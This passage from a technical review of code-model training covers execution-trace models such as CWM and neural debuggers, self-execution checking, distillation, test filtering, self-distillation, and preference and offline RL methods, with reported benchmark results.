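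Longer programs lowered accuracy even under the usual rules. On randomly generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, Gemini's accuracy fell to 69% with the usual rules and 39% with exchanged symbols, and GPT-5-mini's fell to 55% and 17%. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for the complete trace, with every rule and intermediate state, the best score, on the short programs, was only 35%.

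The models may have failed because the answers were long and complicated. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the simpler question of whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. They made the faulty programs by inserting one of five errors into working ones, such as a division by zero or the use of an undeclared variable. When the symbols for multiplication and division are exchanged, `x * 0` is also a division by zero.

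The open coding models in this study still relied on what they had learned in pre-training. They did especially badly with altered rules, and worse as the programs got more complex. Long answers were therefore not the only problem. But neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, and Gemini's results suggest that better training can largely remove this dependence on familiar meanings, at least for short programs.

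### Training on execution traces

If ordinary text records too little about execution, developers can produce text that records it in full. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Zaremba and Sutskever, who trained neural networks to execute programs in 2014. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had Transformers write down the intermediate states and visited lines of a Python function before giving its result. This "scratchpad" worked better than predicting the result directly. Later, SemCoder (2024) used plain-language monologues describing how a program's state changes, and CodeI/O (2025) used predicting inputs and outputs to teach patterns of reasoning.

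Meta's CWM, released in September 2025, took the approach to a much larger scale. It has 32 billion parameters, and its traces alternate between states and actions. A state lists the local variables, and an action is the line of code that Python runs next. Two dots mark a value that has not changed. In a simplified layout, the trace of version B for n = 3 is:

```text
State                      Action
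n = 3                      def total(n):
n ..                       s = 0
n ..  s = 0                for i in range(1, n+1):
n ..  s ..   i = 1         s = s + i
n ..  s = 1  i ..          for i in range(1, n+1):
n ..  s ..   i = 2         s = s + i
n ..  s = 3  i ..          for i in range(1, n+1):
n ..  s ..   i = 3         s = s + i
n ..  s = 6  i ..          for i in range(1, n+1):
n ..  s ..   i ..          return s
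Returned value: 6
```

The model takes the source code as input and learns to predict the execution trace token by token. The training objective is the same as in ordinary pre-training, but errors in predicting execution now directly raise the loss. The traces of versions A and B differ after `s = 3`, so the model has to account for the `+1` to predict the rest of both.

#### The data behind CWM

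The CodeGen Team collected traces from several kinds of program:

- over 120 million Python functions from online sources, with inputs that came from a language model and from fuzzing (trying many semi-random values);
- about 33,000 model-written solutions to contest problems, both correct and incorrect, which gave 70,000 traces;
- the unit tests of more than 21,000 software repositories, including some older versions of their code.

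The team also had another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite many of the traces as explanations in plain language. An explanation can include the reason a step matters or summarise a long loop in one sentence. The team discarded explanations that ended with the wrong result, which left about 75 million.

A separate collection contains 3 million records of a language model agent trying to repair software by editing files, running commands and reading the results. Some bugs were real and came from GitHub, while the team introduced others on purpose, for example by swapping two variables. The team kept the failed attempts because it wanted to teach the model how a computing environment responds.

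CWM was first pre-trained on 8 trillion tokens of general data, about 30% of it code. The traces and agent records were added in mid-training, which continued next-token prediction for another 5 trillion tokens before post-training. Specialised data, mostly or entirely these traces and records, made up 30% of the mid-training data. Another 40% was general code, and the remaining 30% was the same kinds of data as in pre-training, included so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

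#### Accuracy and cost

On CRUXEval, CWM gave the right output 87.7% of the time when it wrote out the full trace, using 497 tokens on average. About 97% of the individual states in those traces were exactly right. Reasoning in ordinary language raised the score to 94.3% but took 1,164 tokens. When CWM had to give the returned value directly in its trace format, it scored only 58.1%, so it needed the written steps.

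Trace training isn't the only way to acquire such skills. The CodeGen Team also built a test of 230 small programs, half of which never terminate, and asked models to identify them. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored 94%. Without reasoning, Qwen scored higher than CWM.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

One problem is the length of the trace. CWM's state-action pairs average about 23 tokens on CRUXEval, and version B needs two pairs per pass through the loop. At that rate, version B's trace would fill CWM's context of 131,000 tokens at around n = 2,900. For n = 1 million, the trace would take about 46 million tokens, while a real computer would run the code in a fraction of a second.

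Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that CWM sometimes runs out of tokens even on benchmarks of short functions. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it ran out on 0.8% of CRUXEval's problems and on 4.1% of a set based on HumanEval, where this caused almost half of its failures.

Most of the other errors on CRUXEval involved strings, which made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To test whether the difficulty came from the programs or the strings, Rahmani nested simple functions. CWM made no mistakes with five nested functions on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data, though there were only ten examples of each type. Its accuracy on string functions was 75% with two nested, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five.

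Rahmani chose string functions that CWM handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, five in a row should succeed about 0.953⁵ = 79% of the time. The measured accuracy was much lower, which suggests that each operation produces a string that is harder to process than the last.

Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization. The characters `-.` form a single token when they stand alone, but that token does not appear among the tokens of `a-.-.b`, so a model that has to split the string at every `-.` can't simply look for a matching token. This explanation fits the errors well, though Rahmani did not test it on a model that reads single characters. Rewriting the failed programs in smaller steps raised accuracy on five functions only from 25% to 28%.

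#### Losing the place in the program

Rahmani also tested long programs made of very simple steps. Each line rearranged the values of five variables, and the model had to give the final arrangement after 8 to 128 lines. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though it wrote down the complete state after each line. GPT-5, working from the same traces, also became less accurate as the programs got longer.

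CWM usually updated the state correctly for the line it had written, but it had miscopied that line from the program, and everything afterward followed from the mistake. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, so that the model had to predict only the states, its accuracy at 128 lines was 90%. If errors are independent, that is about 99.92% accuracy per step.

This result is encouraging for the states, but less practical than it may seem. These programs always run their lines in the order they are written, so a simple script could supply the next line. In a program with loops and branches, the next line depends on the state, so something would have to work out which line comes next.

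#### Skipping parts of the run

Programmers usually use a debugger to stop at a chosen line or run a whole function at once, and then inspect the variables, rather than follow a program line by line. Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger. Their "neural debugger" receives the program's state and a command, such as to step into a function, step over it, jump to its return, or continue to a particular line. It predicts the state after that command without writing out everything in between.

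The largest version started from CWM and trained on a further 50 billion tokens of debugger records. On CRUXEval it predicted the output in one jump 77.9% of the time, compared with CWM's 58.1%. The score rose to 83.2% when the command included the text of the return line. Beck and colleagues also trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on 150 billion tokens. It scored 48.0% without the return line's text and 57.7% with it. Most errors were in the values of variables, and the models were better at predicting which line a jump would end on.

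A model that jumps ahead still has to work out what the skipped steps did, though, and accuracy fell as the models skipped a larger share of the run. A neural debugger could jump to the end of version B for n = 1 million in a few tokens, but to get 500,000,500,000 it would have to do something equivalent to version C's formula, and many loops have no such shortcut.

The neural debugger can also work backwards, from a state to a possible earlier state or input. An ordinary debugger can go back only through a run that has already happened. Given that version B returned 6, the model should infer that n was 3. Often several answers are right. For example, version A returns 0 for both n = 0 and n = 1. When Beck and colleagues accepted any input that produced the required output, their largest model found one for 66.5% of CRUXEval's functions. This ability could be useful for generating tests,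 but they did not try the model on that, or on writing or repairing code.

### From predicting execution to writing code

The CodeGen Team assumed that learning what programs do, and not only how they look, should help a model write them. Its ablation, an experiment that compares training with and without particular data, gives little support for this. The team trained models with 8 billion parameters on different mid-training mixtures, fine-tuned them, and tested them on CRUXEval and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that a model solves by changing an existing repository.

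| Special data in mid-training | CRUXEval, output prediction | CRUXEval, input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Records of changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| GitHub changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| GitHub changes, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Each kind of data mostly improved the task it resembled. Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not improve the software benchmark score, and the models' loss on the correct repairs fell only from 0.55 to 0.54. Adding agent records raised the benchmark score by 3.7 points.

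Rahmani credits code world models with substantial gains on software engineering benchmarks. CWM solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each problem, but the ablation suggests that the traces of Python functions were not the reason. However, the team did not test the agent records without the traces, so the two may work better together. The small models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have helped them use what they had learned about execution.

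Other studies of traces have had mixed results. Rahmani cites one by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), whose models wrote long, accurate traces but improved little at generating code. Another, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), found that traces of human-written functions could make a model worse at reasoning about code. Rahmani takes this as a sign that models may learn the format of a trace without learning the information it contains about the program.

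#### Using predictions to check a draft

A model may have to be trained to use its predictions of what code will do. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues tried this on programming contests in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). They first fine-tuned models on plain-language explanations of real program runs. This step alone raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's CRUXEval score from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then applied reinforcement learning to two tasks at once, solving contest problems and predicting what a given solution would print. Jiang and colleagues' CODERL+ also adds trace prediction to reinforcement learning.

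The models also learned to predict the behaviour of their own programs, which earlier work had found difficult. After training on both tasks, CWM correctly predicted 80.2% of the outputs of its own solutions to contest problems from CodeContests, compared with 57.7% for the released version of CWM.

A model can use these predictions to choose among several drafts. A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests. The model writes a number of solutions, predicts what each would print on those tests, and submits the one it predicts will pass the most. This raised the success rate by a few points (the paper gives both "up to 5.5" and 2 to 8). It helps because models often write solutions that fail the public tests, even though those tests are in the prompt. On the CodeContests problems, Qwen3-32B's solutions passed all the public tests only 56.3% of the time.

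The other use is repair. The model predicts the outputs of its draft, compares them with the expected ones, and either submits the program or writes a new version, up to ten versions in all. The table gives the share of problems solved on the hidden tests.

| Model and feedback | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released CWM, one attempt | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| CWM after more reinforcement learning on contest problems, one attempt | 60.8% | 61.0% |
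| CWM trained on both tasks, repair with predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| The same model, repair with real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement over the released model came from further training on contest problems. Predicted outputs then added 2.4 and 1.3 points, about half of what real execution added.

On CodeContests, 57.8% of the model's first drafts were correct, compared with 60.8% for the model trained only on solving problems. Repair then fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%. So in this experiment, learning to predict execution seems to have made the model better at checking code but no better at writing it the first time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training a model to revise its work gives it less incentive to get the first draft right.

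Whether checking helped also depended on the training. When Maimon and colleagues applied the same repair procedure to the released CWM, its success rate fell by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell by 10.6 and 20.1 points on the same benchmarks. They report that the models struggled to predict the outputs and then ignored the feedback.

Running a short contest program is quick and gives better feedback than any of these predictions. Maimon and colleagues see more promise in predicting execution when it is slow or difficult to set up, and mention a machine-learning benchmark whose runs can take nine hours. They have not tested their method on anything larger than a single file, and they name heavy arithmetic as its main weakness. Programs that take hours to run tend to have very long traces and a lot of arithmetic, so the programs for which simulation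 would save the most time may also be the hardest to simulate.

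## Fine-tuning on selected programs: distillation, test filtering and preference pairs

The hypothetical corpus of 100 answers to the sum task included 30 copies of the faulty version A, so the model with the lowest loss wrote A 30% of the time. Without those 30 copies, the model with the lowest loss would write version B six times out of seven, version C once in seven and version A never. Deleting the copies changes the programs in the corpus but not the loss formula.

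In much of post-training for code, developers keep the next-token loss, or a close relative of it, and choose which programs to apply it to. They may take programs from a stronger model, keep only programs that pass tests, or train the model on its own unchecked output. They can also pair a faulty program with a working one and train the model to prefer the working one.

### Distillation from a stronger model

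In the simplest form of distillation, a strong "teacher" model writes answers to a large set of problems, and a smaller "student" trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The answers often include the teacher's reasoning as well as its final program. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning and Hugging Face's OlympicCoder, two open projects from 2025, trained students on solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for contest problems.

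A student trained this way learns only from what the teacher wrote. If the teacher rarely writes `range(1, n)` in the sum task, its answers don't show how to continue after that mistake, so a student that makes it hasn't been trained to recover.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher gives its probabilities for each next token of the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*). If the student has written `range(1, n)`, a good teacher would give a high probability to `return s + n`, which repairs the program.

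The feedback is also specific to each token. If the student gives `+` and the closing bracket 50% each after `range(1, n`, and the teacher gives them 99% and 1%, the two models differ greatly there and hardly at all where both strongly favor the same token. The drawback is that the teacher has to process everything the student writes, and the developer needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Comparing the two models' probabilities is also much easier if both use the same token list.

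#### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A student can be close to its teacher in different senses. If T(y) is the teacher's probability of an answer y and S(y) the student's, the two usual measures are

forward KL = sum over all y of T(y) × log(T(y) / S(y))

reverse KL = sum over all y of S(y) × log(S(y) / T(y))

The forward KL is the divergence that linked loss to coverage earlier, with the teacher in place of the data. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers therefore lowers it. It is large if the student rarely generates answers that the teacher often generates, while the reverse KL is large if the student often generates answers to which the teacher assigns low probability.

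Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters mostly when the student is too small to do that. In this example, the student is limited to one of two distributions for the sum task.

| Model | A (wrong) | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that spreads its probability | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
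| Student that settles on B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student, which still writes both of the teacher's solutions but gets a third of its programs wrong. Reverse KL is lower for the second, which is right 99% of the time but almost never writes version C. That does no harm here because B always works. On a harder problem, where the teacher's most common approach may fail, a student that no longer uses the other approach might not produce a correct program even in many samples. On-policy distillation can use either measure at each token.

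#### The teacher's ability as a limit

A student model that matches its teacher perfectly fails as often as the teacher does. If the teacher writes version A 10% of the time, the student will too.

Developers can get around this limit by combining several specialist teachers in one student, which may then be better overall than any of its teachers. They can also run the teacher's programs and discard the failures, so that the student learns from programs that are better than the teacher's average output. But discarding failures doesn't help with a problem that the teacher never solves, because no programs are left to learn from.

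Students may also learn less than their teachers could teach them. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 student of 1.7 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student solved 29.7% of 1,024 validation problems after 100 training steps with the paper's method, and 23.3% after 200 steps with a competing method that used the same total number of training answers. Both methods used the same teacher and student, so the teacher's ability can't explain the lower score.

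### Keeping the programs that pass

In test filtering, also known as rejection sampling, a model writes several programs for each problem and then trains on the ones that pass tests. This method doesn't need a stronger model. Developers can repeat the cycle with the improved model.

For a single problem, fine-tuning on samples that pass the tests is closely related to reinforcement learning. Adhinarta and colleagues consider an ideal teacher with the same probabilities as the model, except that all correct answers are boosted by a constant factor. They prove that the first small training step has the same direction whether the model trains on this teacher's answers, moves towards the teacher by on-policy distillation, or follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Test filtering is the limiting case, in which the factor grows and the probability of wrong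 answers goes to zero. The result doesn't cover later steps, when the model differs from the one that wrote the samples.

#### The effect of wrong programs

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much the quality of the filter matters. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote 8 programs for each of 1,500 training problems, and solved 527 of the problems at least once. Zhou and colleagues built three training sets of 1,300 programs each:

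- Programs that passed every test raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points.
- Programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points.
- Programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test left it practically unchanged.

They then mixed correct and incorrect programs in fixed proportions, keeping the problems and the number of programs the same. The gain was 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 5.4 when three quarters were, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. (The all-correct gain differs from the one in the earlier comparison because the set of programs was different.) The gain was almost exactly proportional to the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

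The incorrect programs did harm beyond reducing the number of correct ones in the training set. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a quarter of the correct programs with copies of the remaining ones, the change had no measurable effect. Replacing that quarter with incorrect programs lowered the score by 2.6 points.

Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the filter rejected three quarters of the correct programs for every problem, and other correct programs replaced them, the success rate changed by only −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.74 to +0.63). When a quarter of the accepted programs were wrong, the success rate fell by 1.6 points. This result depends on the experiment keeping the number of programs for each problem constant. A filter that rejects everything the model writes for the hardest problems would do more damage.

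The errors may also matter differently in reinforcement learning, where wrongly failing a correct program teaches the model to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this during training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but the difference on held-out problems was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

More sampling did not make up for a poor filter. Sampling 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when the filter required every test to pass. When the filter accepted partial passes, it added 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

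#### What the filter certifies

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games for the Godot game engine. Their filter checked only whether a game launched without errors. After three rounds of training, the share of games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game the model had not trained on. A more lenient filter, which ignored errors in the game's scripts, accepted 887 of 888 first-round candidates, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. One round of training with the lenient filter brought no improvement.

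However, a game that launches may not follow its written brief. A separate AI judge, which played no part in training, counted the games that did both, and these rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates. Clean launches, which the filter checked for, rose by more, about 33 per 100, so most of the additional games that launched did not follow the brief. The share of launching games that followed the brief fell from roughly 57% before training to 34% afterwards.

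#### When the tests are wrong

The APPS experiments used the test suites that came with the problems, but many developers instead have a model write both the programs and the tests. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They had DeepSeek-V3 write solutions and tests for new problems, filtered the solutions in various ways, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of them, together with a fixed amount of other data.

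Better tests improved the trained model. Its average pass@1 rose by 3 points when DeepSeek-V3 was given a candidate solution and an earlier set of tests, and had to write new tests for edge cases the earlier ones missed. The number of tests mattered less. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one added 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered the score again. One likely reason is that the extra tests disproportionately removed hard problems. In a separate comparison, models trained on a set with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than those trained on an easier set, even though solutions in the harder set had to pass only 60% of their tests.

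Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests also tended to work better than demanding 100%. Zhou and colleagues found that partial passes made poorer training data, and differences in the tests probably explain the conflicting results. When programmers reviewed the simplest kind of model-written test for 300 solutions, they judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Almost half of the solutions that failed these tests passed ones that junior experts wrote. Because a correct program can fail a mistaken test, a lower threshold can bring back correct programs and hard problems. It didn't help with the weakest tests, which already let many wrong programs through.

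Correctness still mattered when the problems were the same. Gureja and colleagues collected two solutions to each of 41,000 problems, one that counted as correct and one that did not. Training on the correct solutions gave a score 3 points higher than training on the others. The difference is modest, given that the "incorrect" solutions passed only 5% of their tests on average. The "correct" ones passed only 85%, so the comparison may understate the value of fully correct solutions.

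### Training on unchecked programs

If tests provide the missing information about behaviour, training a model on its own untested programs should achieve little. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, found large gains from doing exactly that. Their method, which they developed at Apple, has three steps:

1. The model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, at a chosen temperature and with the least likely tokens cut off.
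2. The developer removes empty answers and one-line stubs, but runs nothing and checks nothing else.
3. The model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, and afterwards writes its answers at a separately chosen temperature.

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 exaggerates their differences. Truncation can limit sampling to the k most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p).

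These changes to sampling are essential. A model's own probabilities already give the lowest possible average loss on plain samples from it, so training on them would not change the model on average. The model learns only from the difference between the altered samples and its normal output.

All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested improved on version 6 of LiveCodeBench.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
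|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

The gains were much larger for the two Qwen models that do not reason at length before answering. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, most of the improvement came on medium and hard problems.

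Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better temperature could have produced the same gain without any training. Across many temperatures, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, so tuning the temperature alone would give only about 1 point of the 12.9-point gain.

That the model improved is more certain than the size of the gain. The best result in a separate search over training and sampling settings for the same model was 49.7%. The search chose settings using the benchmark's own problems, which can make the score higher than it would be on new problems. However, the same trained model also improved on an older set of LiveCodeBench problems, from 45.8% to 54.3%.

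#### Precision at some positions, variety at others

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to a conflict between two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token makes sense, such as the closing bracket after `range(1, n+1`. At a "fork", several tokens lead to different solutions. For example, the function body of the sum program can begin with `s` for the loop or `return` for the formula. A low temperature helps the model avoid mistakes at locks but makes it write the same solution nearly every time. Raising the temperature gives more variety at forks but also causes mistakes at locks.

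Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 92%, and eight wrong ones have 1% each. At a fork, two solutions have 80% and 20%. If the model trains on samples drawn at temperature 1 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9, the cut-off removes the wrong tokens at the lock but keeps both solutions at the fork. The last row of the table assumes that the model learns the resulting distribution perfectly.

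| Model and temperature | Right token at the lock | Less common solution at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 0.5 | 99.9% | 6% |
| Original model, 1 | 92% | 20% |
| Original model, 2 | 55% | 33% |
| Trained on truncated samples, 2 | 100% | 33% |

The trained model can use a high temperature without choosing wrong tokens at the locks, where few tokens are correct. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. After training, the model assigned less probability to unlikely tokens overall, and raising the temperature spread its choices among the likely ones much more than before.

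In this small example, cutting off the unlikely tokens before raising the temperature would work just as well, with no training. The software that Zhang and colleagues used applies the temperature first, so their sweep leaves open whether a different sampling method could recover more of the gain.

One of their experiments supports the idea that the correctness of the training programs was not the main cause of the improvement. They sampled at temperature 2 with no cut-off. The outputs were close to gibberish, and about 62% contained no usable code. Training on them still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, as long as the trained model used a cut-off when generating its answers.

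#### Is execution feedback the missing ingredient?

These results count against the simplest version of the semantic gap argument, in which models fall short because their training gives them no information about whether their programs work. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved a great deal without any new information of this kind. It could evidently already write many of the solutions, but the way it sampled tokens made it less likely to produce them.

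These results don't show that a model can do without execution feedback. All six models had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have included test rewards. The method also strengthens whatever the model already favours, right or wrong. If a model assigns 95% probability to the closing bracket after `range(1, n`, training on truncated samples will make it write version A even more reliably, and only outside information or a second look at the program could reveal that A is wrong.

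In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave the model that second look. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 8 solutions to each of about 9,000 coding questions and then judged them itself, with no tests. It tried to guess the question from the solution, checked the facts and logic, and checked the answer. Each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Training on the survivors raised pass@1 from 45.1% to 49.0% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems and from 37.5% to 41.9% on another. (The gain of 8.3 points in the paper's abstract is the sum of these two.)

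When Lee and Liang trained the model on all the programs without checking them, it scored lower than before on both sets. This is the closest to a failed replication of the Apple result, but the model, questions and training settings were different. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8, which reduces variety at forks as well as mistakes at locks, while the best setting in the search by Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 2. That could explain the disagreement, though neither group tested this. Either way, training on unchecked programs doesn't always help.

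A model can also learn from its programs without imitating them. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt software repairs and then explain what went right or wrong, using the record of the attempt and any available test results. They trained it only on the explanations. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for a model they trained with GRPO. That difference is only 6 of 500 problems, so it's weak evidence that explanations work better. But unlike test filtering, this method produces training data even when every attempt fails. On two tasks that the model had failed 64 times out of 64, training on explanations of its failures raised its success rate to about 2% and 3%.

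### Pairs of passing and failing programs

Test filtering throws failed programs away, although they contain information too. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them in pairs. For a problem with a winning program w and a losing program l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off. At the start, the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

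#### Nearly identical programs

Versions A and B differ only in the characters that matter, but their similarity probably weakens the training signal. Their terms cancel exactly up to `range(1, n`, where the programs diverge, and most of the later tokens are the same. Training then raises the probability of `s = s + i` after the right loop header and lowers the probability of the same line after the wrong one. The model's hidden states at these two places are likely to be very similar, so the two changes interfere with each other, and most of the remaining signal comes from a single token.

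The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two programs' changes in log-probability from the starting model, so it can fall while both programs become less likely. Suppose a model starts with 50% on a rejected program A and 50% on a correct program B, and training lowers A to 0.5% and B to 25%. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52. Yet the correct program is now half as likely, and 74.5% of the probability has gone to other programs that may not work. The risk is greater when the two programs are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected program's tokens can easily lower that of the correct program's tokens as well.

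When the programs in a pair are very different, the model can also learn a difference unrelated to the bug. For example, if version C is preferred to version A, the model can lower the loss by learning to avoid loops.

#### Feedback on single functions

One response is to label smaller parts of a program. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, had a strong model split reference solutions into several functions and write tests for each one. The model being trained then wrote its own versions of these functions. The researchers tested each version by putting it into the reference solution, so that mistakes in the model's other functions could not affect the result.

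They added these labels to KTO, a method that learns from programs marked good or bad, without pairs. Like DPO, KTO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. It raises the relative probability of good programs and lowers that of bad ones. The extended version also does this for each function, so it can raise the relative probability of three correct functions in a program that fails because of a fourth.

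The labels were useful for finding faults. Replacing the functions marked wrong with reference versions repaired 74.9% of the failing programs, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. The effect on training was much smaller. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model.

| Training | HumanEval | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
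| Starting model | 86.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 85.4% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO on whole programs | 87.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO with function labels | 87.8% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Nechnech and colleagues report a 27% relative improvement on LiveCodeBench, which is 2.7 percentage points in absolute terms. Function labels account for 1.1 of those points, and for about two additional solutions among the 148 problems in BigCodeBench Hard. The effect is small but may well be real, since the method beat whole-program KTO on both benchmarks with three different random seeds.

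Target-DPO, an earlier method used for comparison, takes pairs from debugging records and concentrates the loss on the tokens that changed. On LiveCodeBench it did no better than ordinary DPO for the model in the table, and the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 5.2% to 1.9%. Knowing where a program went wrong is evidently not enough to make these losses work well on pairs of nearly identical programs.

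### Offline reinforcement learning and collapse

Developers can also use failed programs without pairing them or comparing the model with a frozen copy. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,321 Python programs people had submitted for 609 programming problems. They call the method offline because each program already had a recorded result, so they didn't have to sample or run any programs during training.

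A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it gave a wrong answer, −0.5 if it crashed or ran out of time, and −1 if it did not compile. The algorithm compared each program's reward with those of three others for the same problem to get a weight A, which is positive for better programs and negative for worse ones. The loss is

loss = −(average of A × log π(program))

When A is positive, this is the ordinary next-token loss times a constant. If A is negative, the loss changes sign, so training makes the program less likely.

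The table shows results on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, over ten passes through the data.

| Model | Before training | Best result | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Training took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. In two examples from before this training, Qwen 0.5B repeated the task and then wrote unrelated words instead of a program, so much of its rise from 0% to 48% may come from learning to answer with code. On the harder APPS problems, its pass@1 improved by no more than 1.7 points at any level of difficulty. Qwen 7B's rise from 64% to 79% is better evidence that the model learned to write better programs, but its best result came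 after a single pass.

#### Why the models collapsed

Anand and colleagues link the collapse to growing variance in the log-probabilities that the models gave to the programs' tokens. This variance exceeded 3,000 in two runs that ended at 0%. It stayed below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates, which didn't collapse but hardly improved either. Most models did best as the variance was starting to rise, so the researchers recommend monitoring it and stopping training early.

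A possible reason is that the loss has no lower limit when the weight is negative, whereas the ordinary next-token loss can't fall below 0. With a negative weight, the loss keeps falling as a program's probability approaches 0. Reducing the probability of version A from 50% to 1% lowers its logarithm by 3.9, and reducing it from 1% to 0.01% lowers the logarithm by another 4.6. The second step reduces the loss by more, although it prevents less than one additional failure in 100 attempts. The large changes to the model can also damage its other predictions, including those for correct programs that share most of their text with the faulty one. DPO is less exposed to this problem because its loss levels off once the gap between the programs is large.

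The measurements fit this account. Anand and colleagues compared the score of the model's highest-scoring next token with the score of the token in the data. The gap was close to zero before training. It then grew for both passing and failing programs, usually faster for failing ones, and a large gap for failing programs was associated with collapse. Anand and colleagues interpret the growth for passing programs as the model assigning higher scores to some correct programs than to others, but it could also be a sign that training lowered the scores of text that correct and faulty programs share. They did not run an experiment to separate these explanations.

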